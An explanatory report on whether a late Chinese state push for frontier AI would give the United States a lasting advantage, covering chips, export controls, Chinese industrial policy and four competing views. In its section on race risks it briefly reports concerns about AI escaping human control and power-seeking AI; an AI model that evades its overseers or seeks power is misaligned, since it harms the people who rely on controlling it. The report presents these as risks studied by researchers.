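# Chinese state mobilisation for AI, and whether a late start would leave the United States a lasting advantage

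## The question and the background it needs

American firms, chiefly Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and Chinese firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek follow. In testimony to a House committee, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan (2026) put China's best models "several months or more" behind. Many analysts think that the Chinese state has not yet made a full effort to close this gap. If they are right, Beijing could later begin a state-directed push to build the most capable systems, perhaps once AI has shown a clear military use. If US firms already had a clear lead by then, would China's late start leave the United States with a lasting advantage?

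A late Chinese mobilisation for AI would leave the United States a lasting advantage only if three things are true. First, China must be holding back now, so that it can increase its effort later. Second, mobilisation, which means redirecting money, people, firms and materials to one goal ahead of ordinary commercial and budget priorities, must take long enough for the American lead to survive or grow. Third, whatever the United States gains in the meantime must last.

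Any one of these can fail while the other two hold. Suppose Beijing is already trying as hard as it can and lacks only chips. The United States might still win a lasting lead, but the chip shortage would be the cause, and a change in Beijing's attitude would make little difference. Or suppose China is holding back but could catch up within a year by copying what American firms had already proved to work. Then starting late would hardly set it back. Or mobilisation might take five years and leave China with the same systems, while the Americans had used their head start mainly to sell more office software. The United States would then have had a real lead, but kept little of it.

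Whether China is late also depends on which part of the competition is meant. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides it into compute (the chips), models and applications, and a government can be early in one and late in another. The case for "late" is strongest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Chan told Congress that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. Others dispute this. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research institute, holds that Beijing has already written AGI into its plans for modernisation, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says China has not played down AGI. "Late" looks plainly wrong for adoption, the spread of AI use through firms, government and the armed forces, because CSET finds China ahead of the United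 States in spreading AI through society. "Late" does not fit chips either, where Chan compares the Chinese effort to the Manhattan Project.

### What a frontier model takes to build and run

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. It is a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it by feeding it text, code and images and repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its outputs. Running the model's calculations on each user's request is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, the processing power of specialised chips. Analysts often measure compute in H100-equivalents, multiples of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, stresses that compute is needed for both. A country short of chips has to choose between training a better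 model and letting more people use the one it has.

The two countries differ most in chips. *Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%. The United States also leads in spending. By Chan's figures, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI investors, plans to spend a little over $53 billion across three years.

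Electricity and people favour China more. American data centres now reach a gigawatt or more each, and Chan warns of an energy bottleneck in the United States. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, though about 80% of it was solar and wind, which rarely run at full output. Haiqing Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, reports that half of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2025 were born in China, but this figure does not show where they work. Better methods get more out of the same hardware, so talent can make up for some missing chips, but researchers need chips to test their ideas. The AI Futures Project points out that OpenAI spends six times as much on compute as on labour.

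A country that is behind can also catch up by cheaper means than invention. One is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses several Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale. Distillation suits a fast follower, a country or firm that copies a proven technology soon after the leader, at lower cost and risk. Chan thinks it explains only part of Chinese progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published innovations of their own.

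### Export controls

Export controls are legal limits on what companies may sell abroad. The relevant ones here are US and allied rules that limit China's access to advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, administers the American rules, which also bind many foreign companies because they cover some goods that foreign factories make with American technology. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rules are meant to make it harder for Chinese companies to get the chips that frontier models require, whether the models are for military or commercial use.

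Washington had already cut the Chinese company Huawei off from its Taiwanese chip manufacturer during the first Trump administration. The broader controls date from 2022, and Morrison Foerster, Chan and MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline from a German institute that studies China, between them give the main steps:

- **October 2022:** Washington restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them, with a second set of rules a year later.
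- **December 2024:** A further round tightens the limits on chipmaking equipment and adds restrictions on memory chips.
- **January to May 2025:** The outgoing Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, and the Trump administration then announces that it will not enforce it.
- **November 2026:** A new rule formally rescinds most of that scheme and requires licences for chips bound for data centres, in any country, that provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China.

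The last of these deals with renting. A Chinese company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent one over the internet from a data centre in a third country. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions this way.

### How the Chinese state steers technology

Matt Sheehan's *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?* explains that the Communist Party holds the real power over AI policy. The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior leaders under the general secretary, Xi Jinping, leads the party. It occasionally holds a study session, at which an outside expert lectures the leaders on a subject they want officials to take seriously. It held one on AI in April 2025. According to Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, the lecturer was Zheng Nanning, an engineer from Xi'an Jiaotong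 University who had founded a well-known contest for self-driving vehicles. MERICS notes that Xi used the session to call for an "independent and controllable" Chinese supply of AI hardware and software.

Party commissions turn such wishes into directions for the ministries. In 2023 the leadership set up a commission for science and technology and had the science ministry serve as its office. Five-year plans set priorities for the whole economy; the current one, the fifteenth, runs from 2026 to 2030. The State Council, China's cabinet, also issues programmes for single fields. Its two large AI programmes are the New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 and AI Plus, issued in August 2025 to spread AI use through the economy and public services.

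The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, is responsible for coordinating the ministries' work on AI. Sheehan reports that the leadership gave it this job after ChatGPT showed how far behind China was. Beijing never announced the arrangement, and he says outsiders cannot tell how well it works. His account is consistent with MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), the industry ministry's plan to bring AI into factories, which the NDRC signed as one of eight agencies.

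Provinces and cities carry out most of the policy. They rely more on money than on orders, and Cheng (2025) finds that they use financial support to align AI firms with the central government's aims. They also compete with one another, because officials still win promotion largely through local growth. This leads to a good deal of duplication. In 2025 Xi himself complained about provinces all chasing AI, computing power and electric cars, asking, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" In *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era*, a study for the research organisation RAND, DiPippo, Sine and Lenain (2026) judge that the system coordinates better when setting an agenda and mobilising than when executing. This unevenness would affect how fast a late push could go.

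Much of the money moves through guidance funds, in which a government supplies the first capital, sets the priorities and leaves daily management to professionals. DiPippo and colleagues count fewer than 100 of these funds in 2014 and more than 2,100 by 2024. Commitments had passed ¥13 trillion by 2025, but the funds had invested only about half of that. The best known, the national semiconductor fund or "Big Fund", raised ¥139 billion in its first round, ¥200 billion in 2019 and ¥344 billion in 2024. Local funds' contracts require them to invest locally, so they often back a weak local firm over a strong one elsewhere.

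Private companies do much of the work on frontier models and pay for most of it. DiPippo and colleagues write that Beijing keeps heavy industry and security-sensitive sectors for state-owned enterprises and leaves fast-moving fields, including AI, to private firms. Yu quotes an official slogan in which the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. These firms still answer to the Party. State bodies hold "golden shares" in Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, which are stakes of only 1 to 2% that carry board seats and vetoes. DeepSeek, which began as a private company, is now partly state-owned, according to the Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). But most of the pressure on firms comes through incentives. Charles Sun, a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), observes that the state does not tell firms which models to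 build, but uses procurement and subsidies to make the options it prefers the cheapest.

For a few goals Beijing goes further and uses what it calls the whole-nation system (*juguo tizhi*), which concentrates national resources on one chosen technical aim. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi’s ‘New National System’* reports that official accounts credit this system with China's progress in Covid vaccines, semiconductors and lunar exploration, though the state is judging its own work. The accounts do indicate that in a full mobilisation for frontier AI, the central government would choose the goal and the participants, whereas today it mostly shapes the market around them.

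### What would count as an advantage

Writers on the subject use "advantage" for at least three different things, and some of their disagreements come from that.

The simplest advantage is reaching a capability first. Its value depends on the lead time, which is how long the follower takes to reach the same capability, but even a short lead can matter. Anthropic gives the example of its own Mythos Preview, a model that can find and combine software flaws without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had the same tool.

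Anthropic argues that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months. The AI Futures Project expects the American lead to shrink almost to nothing by 2030 if Washington enforces its chip controls poorly, and to last to 2035 or beyond if it enforces them well. Both estimates come from advocates of stricter controls, and Anthropic also competes with Chinese AI companies.

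A durable advantage is a gain in power that outlasts the technical lead, either because it remains after the follower has acquired the same technology or because it stops the follower from acquiring it at all. In the extreme case, called a decisive strategic advantage, the lead is large enough to let its holder overrule every rival. The essay series Situational Awareness predicts something like this from superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, which it says "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Anthropic is more guarded. It rejects the word "race" because nobody crosses a finish line and wins for good, but it also writes that more compute can compound into a "durable lead in AI itself". That phrase describes a long technical lead, which may or may not turn into lasting power.

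A country can also gain power by using AI widely, even if another country builds the best models. Analysts at JPMorganChase describe the United States as betting on frontier capability and China as betting on adoption and on AI in physical systems. So the length of a lead matters less than it seems to. A six-month lead could be enough if the leader used it to cripple its rival's programme, but a ten-year lead could matter little if the follower used slightly weaker models in every factory and ministry.

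## The main views, each at its strongest

Most analysts agree that American models are ahead, but they disagree about how much a late push would set China back. Four positions cover most of the disagreement. Some hold that Washington can make the lead last, because China is short of chips and cannot fix the shortage quickly. Others answer that China has already begun to mobilise, so the United States will not benefit from a late start. Critics of both think that China is not racing at all, and that American racing might provoke it to start. Many doubt that a lead in AI matters much, either because rivals soon copy it or because power comes from using AI widely.

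### The lead can be made to last

The AI Futures Project and Anthropic make the fullest case for this view. Neither numbers its premises, but together they come to this:

1. Compute decides how good a country's AI can be. Talent and clever methods cannot make up for a large shortage of it.
2. The United States and its allies control the supply of advanced chips, and China cannot build a supply of its own before the 2030s.
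3. Washington can close most of the gaps through which Chinese firms still get American chips and copy American models.
4. AI will transform economic and military power before China has solved its chip problem.
5. A country that is clearly ahead at that point gains power that the follower cannot easily take back.

Conclusion: the United States can turn its present lead into a durable advantage, provided that it enforces its chip controls strictly and soon.

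The argument rests mostly on chips. The best ones come from the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which depends on equipment from the United States and its allies. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, is trying to replace TSMC's output, but its factories get fewer usable chips from each batch, and the chips perform worse. To catch up fully, China would need extreme ultraviolet lithography, a way of printing very fine circuits with short-wavelength light. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, has ever built the machines. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if Washington keeps enforcing its export controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if Washington enforces them well and extends them to key equipment. On this view, starting late would put China at such a disadvantage because a government can hire researchers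 and build power stations within a few years, but it can't build an advanced chip industry that quickly.

The AI Futures Project doubts that talent could make up for China's missing chips, even though China graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the United States. Methods leak constantly in both directions, through published papers, poached staff and conversations with a rival's model, so neither country gets far ahead on methods alone. Where there is a gap, the United States is probably ahead. Early reports put the cost of training DeepSeek's R1 model at $6 million, but later analysis suggested a real cost closer to $1.6 billion, and DeepSeek had bought a large number of chips just before export controls took effect. In the Project's model of AI-assisted research, a shortage of compute holds back even an enormous workforce, so having two to four times as much human talent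 would help China very little.

Anthropic adds that Chinese laboratories have stayed close despite the controls by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and by using American models both for distillation and as tools for their own research. If Washington closed both routes, Anthropic expects the gap would widen without further action, because the American supply of compute is growing faster. It cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of total processing power at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, and a study estimating that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. More compute allows more experiments, which yield better methods, and the resulting models help to build their successors.

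In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, the United States leads by 12 to 24 months, so China gets the equivalent of that year's best American models in 2029 or 2030. The United States and its allies use the interval to repair weaknesses in their computer networks, write the international rules for AI, attract partners and skilled people, and negotiate with Beijing from a stronger position. More partners mean a larger market for American AI, and the revenue helps fund a larger lead. The advantage Anthropic describes therefore builds up through many small gains and does not depend on a single decisive event.

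Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument. It asks Washington for tighter chip controls, which would weaken its Chinese competitors; action against distillation, which would protect its product; and help in exporting American AI, which would widen its market. Its forecast may still be right, and the AI Futures Project, which has no models to sell, takes a similar view of chips. Anthropic also cites executives at Chinese laboratories who name compute as their main constraint, but they too have an interest, since they would like to buy more American chips.

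Some of what Anthropic asked for has already happened. In May 2026 it complained that American law covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet, and that a bill to fix this had stalled in the Senate after passing the House by 369 votes to 22. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 now restricts such use. The AI Futures Project thinks the rest would be cheap. It puts the budget of the agency that enforces the controls at only $200 million, and believes a few hundred million dollars more could decide the contest.

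### China is already mobilising

If Beijing has already started, the United States cannot plan on a late start. Matthew Johnson argues this in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to report on the security effects of trade with China, had drawn the policy conclusion a year earlier. Their combined case runs:

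1. The Communist Party's leaders treat AGI as a national goal and have written it into their plans for modernisation.
2. They pursue frontier research and adoption together, so heavy spending on adoption is no sign that they are neglecting the frontier.
3. The Chinese state can direct laboratories, firms and local governments towards this goal, and it is already doing so.
4. The first country to reach AGI will gain a large advantage over the others.

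Conclusion: the United States cannot count on Chinese delay, and needs an organised national effort of its own.

Johnson argues that the Party regards frontier research and adoption as parts of a single strategy. Adoption brings growth, which helps the Party stay legitimate, while frontier research gives it general AI that no foreign government can cut off. He is disputing a common reading of AI Plus, that Beijing wants useful applications and leaves AGI to the Americans. As evidence, he traces the idea of general intelligence from the 2017 AI plan, through programmes in Beijing, Shanghai and several provinces, to AI Plus.

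Johnson also describes a division of labour that would already count as mobilisation. The state builds computing centres, funds research and competitions, and sets the standards by which officials judge models. Firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance then have to turn breakthroughs into products on a large scale. Johnson calls this the "new national system", an updated form of the whole-nation system. He expects more prescriptive targets for compute and model capability in the short run, and new national programmes after that. On the Jamestown Foundation's account, then, the state has been mobilising in stages since 2017, so asking when it will start is a mistake.

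The first of the 32 recommendations in the Commission's November 2024 annual report called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, an article by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete. MeriTalk reported that the plan also gave the Pentagon a part. The name refers to the American wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but the Commission had in mind something less like a secret government laboratory. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the government would work through contracts with AI companies, and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover.

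The Commission asserted its main factual premise, that China was racing, without arguing for it. Its report put the two countries "neck and neck" across critical technologies, as The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* noted, and the commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. But Lovely found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages recommending an American race. Johnson's article, published about a year later, supplies the missing argument, which makes the view much stronger.

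Official bodies in Washington have since broadened the charge against China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report on Chinese models, finds that China gives away open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent on them. It says that state policy and capital support this strategy, which it compares to the spread of cheap Huawei equipment through American telephone networks. An observer waiting for a Chinese Manhattan Project could miss this kind of mobilisation because it would not look like one giant laboratory. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission also now looks beyond AGI. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) covers the "AI tech stack", the layers of chips, data centres and software on which AI runs, and China's use of data as an asset.

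### China is not racing, and American racing could make it start

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge who studies the risks of frontier AI, and the researcher Kristy Loke read the same Chinese policies and reach the opposite conclusion. They set out their reading in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in September 2025. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, explain why it would be dangerous to get this wrong. Put together, the argument is:

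1. Beijing is not now racing to AGI. It wants AI mainly for economic development.
2. Chinese leaders watch what the United States does, and an open American race could persuade them to join it.
3. A race between the two countries could end in American defeat, in war, or in humans losing control of AI.
4. China is willing to cooperate on the risks of AI, and cooperation would make those outcomes less likely.

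Conclusion: the United States should avoid provoking a race and should work on safety, with China where it can and alone where it cannot.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say that most of China's influential policy advisers regard today's AI as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to get there. The top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and may not even want it. They want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Johnson sees AI Plus as part of an AGI strategy, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke see the government strengthening its commitment to adoption. They also point to an April 2025 law that promised private firms stronger protection, which suggests the state is loosening its control of business, whereas a full mobilisation would tighten it. In The Wire China, they conclude that there is a race to AGI, but that it is among American companies, which cite the Chinese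 threat when they ask for energy, copyrighted data and lighter regulation.

Rendall and his co-authors are a little more careful about Beijing. They say that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first, and that neither China nor the United States has yet imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. Washington has not raced consistently either, since it has allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. This is a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe, so the other takes similar steps.

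The most obvious of the three dangers in their title is that the United States might lose. At most one country can win a race to superintelligence, and nobody can be sure which. The second danger is war. Governments cannot count AI capability the way they count missiles, so both sides could enter a crisis believing they were stronger. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage might also attack before that happened. Rendall and colleagues think such an attack is unlikely for now, because most policymakers would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. It would become more likely if one side's systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

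They worry most about loss of control. If an AI escaped human control, neither government would have gained anything. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race favours whoever takes the least care. A race also takes time and money away from making AI pursue the goals people intend, and makes it harder for the two countries to work on that problem together. In a 2023 survey that they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

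Their remedy requires little trust, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about safety. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues would begin by bringing Chinese experts into the existing international forums on AI safety. The American and Chinese governments are at least talking about AI. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, wrote that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were expected to continue their dialogue at a summit in Shenzhen that November.

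### Leads in AI erode, or count for less than adoption

The fourth view consists of two arguments that people often run together. Either would be enough to deny the United States a durable advantage.

On erosion:

1. Knowledge of how to build AI spreads so quickly that a follower matches the leader within months.
2. The leader cannot do anything in those months that permanently changes the balance of power.

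On adoption:

1. A country gains power from AI by using it throughout its economy and armed forces.
2. Having the best model does not ensure that a country will use AI best.

Conclusion, from either pair: a lead at the frontier will not by itself give the United States lasting power, even if China starts late.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that a lead in AI erodes. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the claim that governments must drop safety rules to win. He says this claim relies on the "Durable Lead Assumption", that a burst of speed can produce a gap which rivals "cannot quickly erase or leap-frog". He considers the usual reasons for expecting a lead to last: the cost of data centres, the chip controls, and the difficulty of replacing a model that customers have built into their systems. He says none of these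 has kept the gap open. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models' answers, the best American model's margin over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure at the time and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment.

Abiri attributes this to the technology itself. Costs fall fast, so a follower pays much less than the leader did. Training a model to the level of GPT-3, an early OpenAI system, cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Developers openly released about two-thirds of the major models of 2023, and researchers take their skills with them when they change jobs. His measurements show that a gap can close quickly, but they stop in early 2025, so they don't show that it has stayed closed. They also draw on users' votes, which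 are a weak test of how well models do difficult work.

Others have since updated this argument. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. It argues that models are becoming commodities and that no laboratory keeps customers for long. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* calls China an aggressive fast follower whose laboratories are only months behind and operate at a fraction of the cost. It considers a sustained, decisive American advantage unlikely.

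Abiri concedes that, even with fast copying, sacrificing safety rules for speed might be rational if a single year of superiority brought decisive strategic benefits. The argument from fast copying therefore also assumes that the leader can do nothing irreversible while it is ahead. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern defended that assumption in a comment that Obsolete reprinted, using a case very close to a late start. In it, the United States reaches AGI and shows it to the world, Xi realises his mistake and declares a national emergency, and China has its own AGI within a year. "Then what?" Gwern asks. Washington could spend the year sabotaging or bombing Chinese laboratories, which it might well refuse to do. It could sell China the technology. Or it could enjoy a year of very fast economic growth and then face a rival with the same tools. Gwern objects that people who want to race have not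 said which of these they would choose.

On the adoption view, the American lead may last, but its value is in doubt. Kyle Chan, in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, says that Chinese companies compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products. They have fewer chips, so they have to get more out of each one. Some store a model's numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory it needs. They give models away so that developers abroad will build on them, then charge for support and related services. They also put AI into cars, phones, delivery vehicles and robots, where China's cheap manufacturing gives it an advantage. Chan regards this as a different bet on how AI will matter. He worries that the United States is tying much of its economy to a risky bet on AGI, and asks "if it is even running the right race".

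Colin Kahl, a Stanford political scientist and former senior Pentagon official, accepts in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), an essay for Foreign Affairs, that American firms have the best models and most of the world's AI compute. But he argues that countries also compete over chips and data centres, over whose technology the rest of the world uses, and over AI in factories, vehicles and weapons, and that a lead in one area does not automatically carry over to the others. He therefore thinks the most plausible outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which American firms would sell the most advanced services, while Chinese firms would spread slightly weaker and cheaper ones around the world and build AI into machines.

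*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, argues that the United States could fall behind in adopting AI. The Pentagon buys slowly and does not get early access to the newest models, while China's policy of joining civilian and military technology helps its armed forces adopt commercial products quickly. China also leads the world in installing industrial robots. Kahl and Mitre still want Washington to enforce strict export controls, since keeping the best chips out of China is compatible with believing that adoption matters more than having the best model.

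Even Anthropic accepts part of this. It ranks model intelligence as the most important of four fronts, but says China could make up for slightly weaker AI by putting it to use faster and more effectively. Its disagreement with Kahl is therefore partly one of degree. Stefan Bauschard, a critic of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a sharper challenge in *The Race to What?* (2026). He asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should suddenly matter so little.

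### The same facts about Beijing, opposite policies

The case for extending the American lead does not have to depend on whether Beijing is racing. The AI Futures Project's scenario has China pooling its chips in one national effort from 2026, but the Project calls this a conservative assumption, because a slower China would leave the United States further ahead. Anthropic describes the Chinese Communist Party as highly motivated to lead in AI, but its case for tighter controls would still hold if the Party were not. Someone could accept everything Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say about Beijing and still want to extend the lead, because a rival that is not trying is easier to outpace, and each year it waits adds a year to that lead.

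Rendall and colleagues see the same restraint as a reason for the United States to hold back, because American racing could end it. The two camps differ partly over what an angry, fully mobilised China could do. If chips decide the outcome and China cannot get them, provoking Beijing carries little risk, because China could not catch up in time. Rendall and colleagues answer that a country losing a race can still start a war, or abandon safety in the hope of catching up.

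The other disagreement is about how a lead affects safety. Anthropic argues that a close race tempts companies to release models too early and governments to put off regulation, so a comfortable lead makes everyone safer. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued that a country well ahead could use some of its lead to make the technology safe, and could then negotiate rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan requires China to stand by while the United States builds a superintelligence, and then to give in to threats or be defeated with acceptable losses. The plan also requires an American government that would use its lead for safety, and they see little sign of one. They add that a superintelligence that only one government controls could serve a dictator at home as well as one abroad.

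The AI Futures Project says it would most like both countries to stop racing and agree on a framework for developing AI responsibly. Its advice on chips is for people who intend to race anyway.

### How the views depend on timing

The cases for and against a lasting US lead both depend on when transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that changes economic and military power on a very large scale. The AI Futures Project expects the crucial period to be 2027 and 2028, when AI systems begin to speed up the development of their successors. It agrees that "China will be in a strong position" if this happens only in the 2030s. By then China could be making its own chips in large numbers, and its advantage in electricity would matter more. Anthropic expects transformative systems by 2028 and warns that the chance to secure a lead may not last long. In both views, the chip controls give the United States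 a limited time to gain its advantage.

The opposing case is stronger if AI progress is slower, because a lead takes time to erode. If AI improved so fast that a few months' lead amounted to several generations of models, a follower might finish copying a system only after its owner had used it to change the balance of power. Adoption takes even longer than copying, because firms have to build robots, reorganise factories and retrain staff, and even a country that is good at this needs years to see the benefit. AI Frontiers relies on growing doubts about imminent AGI when it dismisses the idea of a dominant AI power. The Lowy Institute quotes the China analyst Dan Wang, who rejects the idea of a decisive strategic advantage and thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck.

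Experts' forecasts for AGI vary enough to support either side. In the 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. The AI Futures Project thinks strict controls could delay China's independence in chips until 2040 at the latest, so if the survey were right, the American advantage in compute would run out before it mattered most. But experts' timelines have shortened quickly since the survey. Many now expect AGI within a decade, and a few say it has already arrived.

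The fear of provoking a race depends less on when advanced AI arrives, though an early arrival would make it more urgent by leaving less time for safety research. An early arrival would also give a Chinese state programme less time to produce results, whether or not one is already under way.

### Which premises each view needs

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, trace much of the argument over AI strategy to three hidden assumptions about whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs are easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Jake Sullivan was Joe Biden's national security adviser. The four views also differ on whether Washington will enforce its controls, how Beijing would react to an American race, and what a lead is worth. In the table, "true" means a view needs the premise to be true, "false"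 means it needs the premise to be false, and a dash means it does not depend on the premise. The two arguments of the fourth view have separate columns because they depend on different premises.

| Premise | The lead can last | China is already mobilising | China is not racing | Leads erode | Adoption counts for more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese state is already pushing for AGI | – | true | false | – | – |
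| China cannot get enough advanced chips before the 2030s | true | – | – | – | – |
| Washington will enforce its chip controls and curb distillation | true | – | – | – | – |
| Chinese firms will keep matching American models within months, whatever Washington does | false | – | – | true | – |
| Transformative AI arrives before China has its own chip supply | true | – | – | false | false |
| A lead of a year or two can become lasting power | true | true | – | false | false |
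| Wide use of AI adds more to national power than having the best model | false | – | – | – | true |
| An American race would push Beijing into racing | – | – | true | – | – |
| The dangers of a race outweigh the gains from winning it | false | false | true | – | – |

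## Does Beijing treat advanced AI as a priority?

Beijing plainly treats AI as a priority. There is much less evidence that it treats AGI as one, and hardly any public evidence that it is trying to win a race to superintelligence. These are separate claims, though people arguing about China's ambitions often conflate them, for example by citing a target for AI in factories as proof of a race to superintelligence. A government can want AI in every factory and clinic without expecting machines to match skilled people at most intellectual work. It can also fund research on such machines without caring much whether the Americans build them first.

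The claims about AGI and superintelligence are the most relevant to whether China is holding back. Official plans are useful evidence because Chinese officials read them closely to learn what the leadership will reward.

### What the plans call for

In its 2017 AI plan, the State Council aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. The planners may also have had AGI in mind, depending on how one reads a research topic from the plan that Matthew Johnson quotes in his article for the Jamestown Foundation, "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory". The Chinese phrase contains the characters officials later used for AGI, but it could just as well mean general mathematical models for AI. Johnson is inconsistent on this point, because he also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 "stopped short" of naming AGI.

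In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT became a sensation, the Politburo called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the phrase Chinese writers use to translate AGI. But the phrase literally means "general-purpose artificial intelligence", and they also use it for any system that can do many kinds of task, as ChatGPT already could. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, examined the phrase in a staged debate between a "Believer", who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a "Skeptic", who doesn't. The Believer argues that people in the field were talking about almost nothing but AGI that spring, so the leaders must at least have discussed machines with human-level intelligence. The Skeptic looks at what officials did next.

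The Party press usually explains major Politburo announcements. A couple of months after this one, an article in People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, contrasted general-purpose AI with specialised AI and described general-purpose AI as being in its "early stages". The writer used the term for systems that can do several jobs, not for machines that outthink people. The industry ministry then opened a funding round that included AGI as one theme, alongside humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects it described aimed for data centres with 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000. The officials responsible for acting on the Politburo's wish evidently did not take it as an order to race.

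Xi's language was more competitive in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. At the Politburo's study session on AI, he urged his colleagues to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (占领先机、赢得优势). This is the closest any of these official texts comes to the language of a race. But Xi was speaking about AI as a whole, from basic theory to industrial use, and he wanted companies to lead in linking the two. Johnson calls the speech a "tacit endorsement" of AGI, and "tacit" is accurate because none of the passages he quotes mentions AGI.

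AI Plus followed in August 2025. It calls for AI devices, applications and agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) to reach 70% "penetration" by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and to be everywhere by 2035. Arcesati, in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, regards these figures as aspirations that show Party officials and firms where Beijing wants them to direct their efforts. Johnson thinks AI Plus also made AGI a benchmark of national modernisation. Yet the passages he quotes concern agents, models for scientific research, companies built around AI and the use of AI in government. Both very capable general models and good ordinary ones would help with all of these.

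### One clause in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 is the best single document for comparing Beijing's priorities, because it had to cover all of them. Martin Chorzempa, an economist writing for DigiChina, counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan of 2021. Computing power gets a full chapter, as VandeHei (2026) points out in *Inside China's mind on AI*, and AI Plus has its own action plan.

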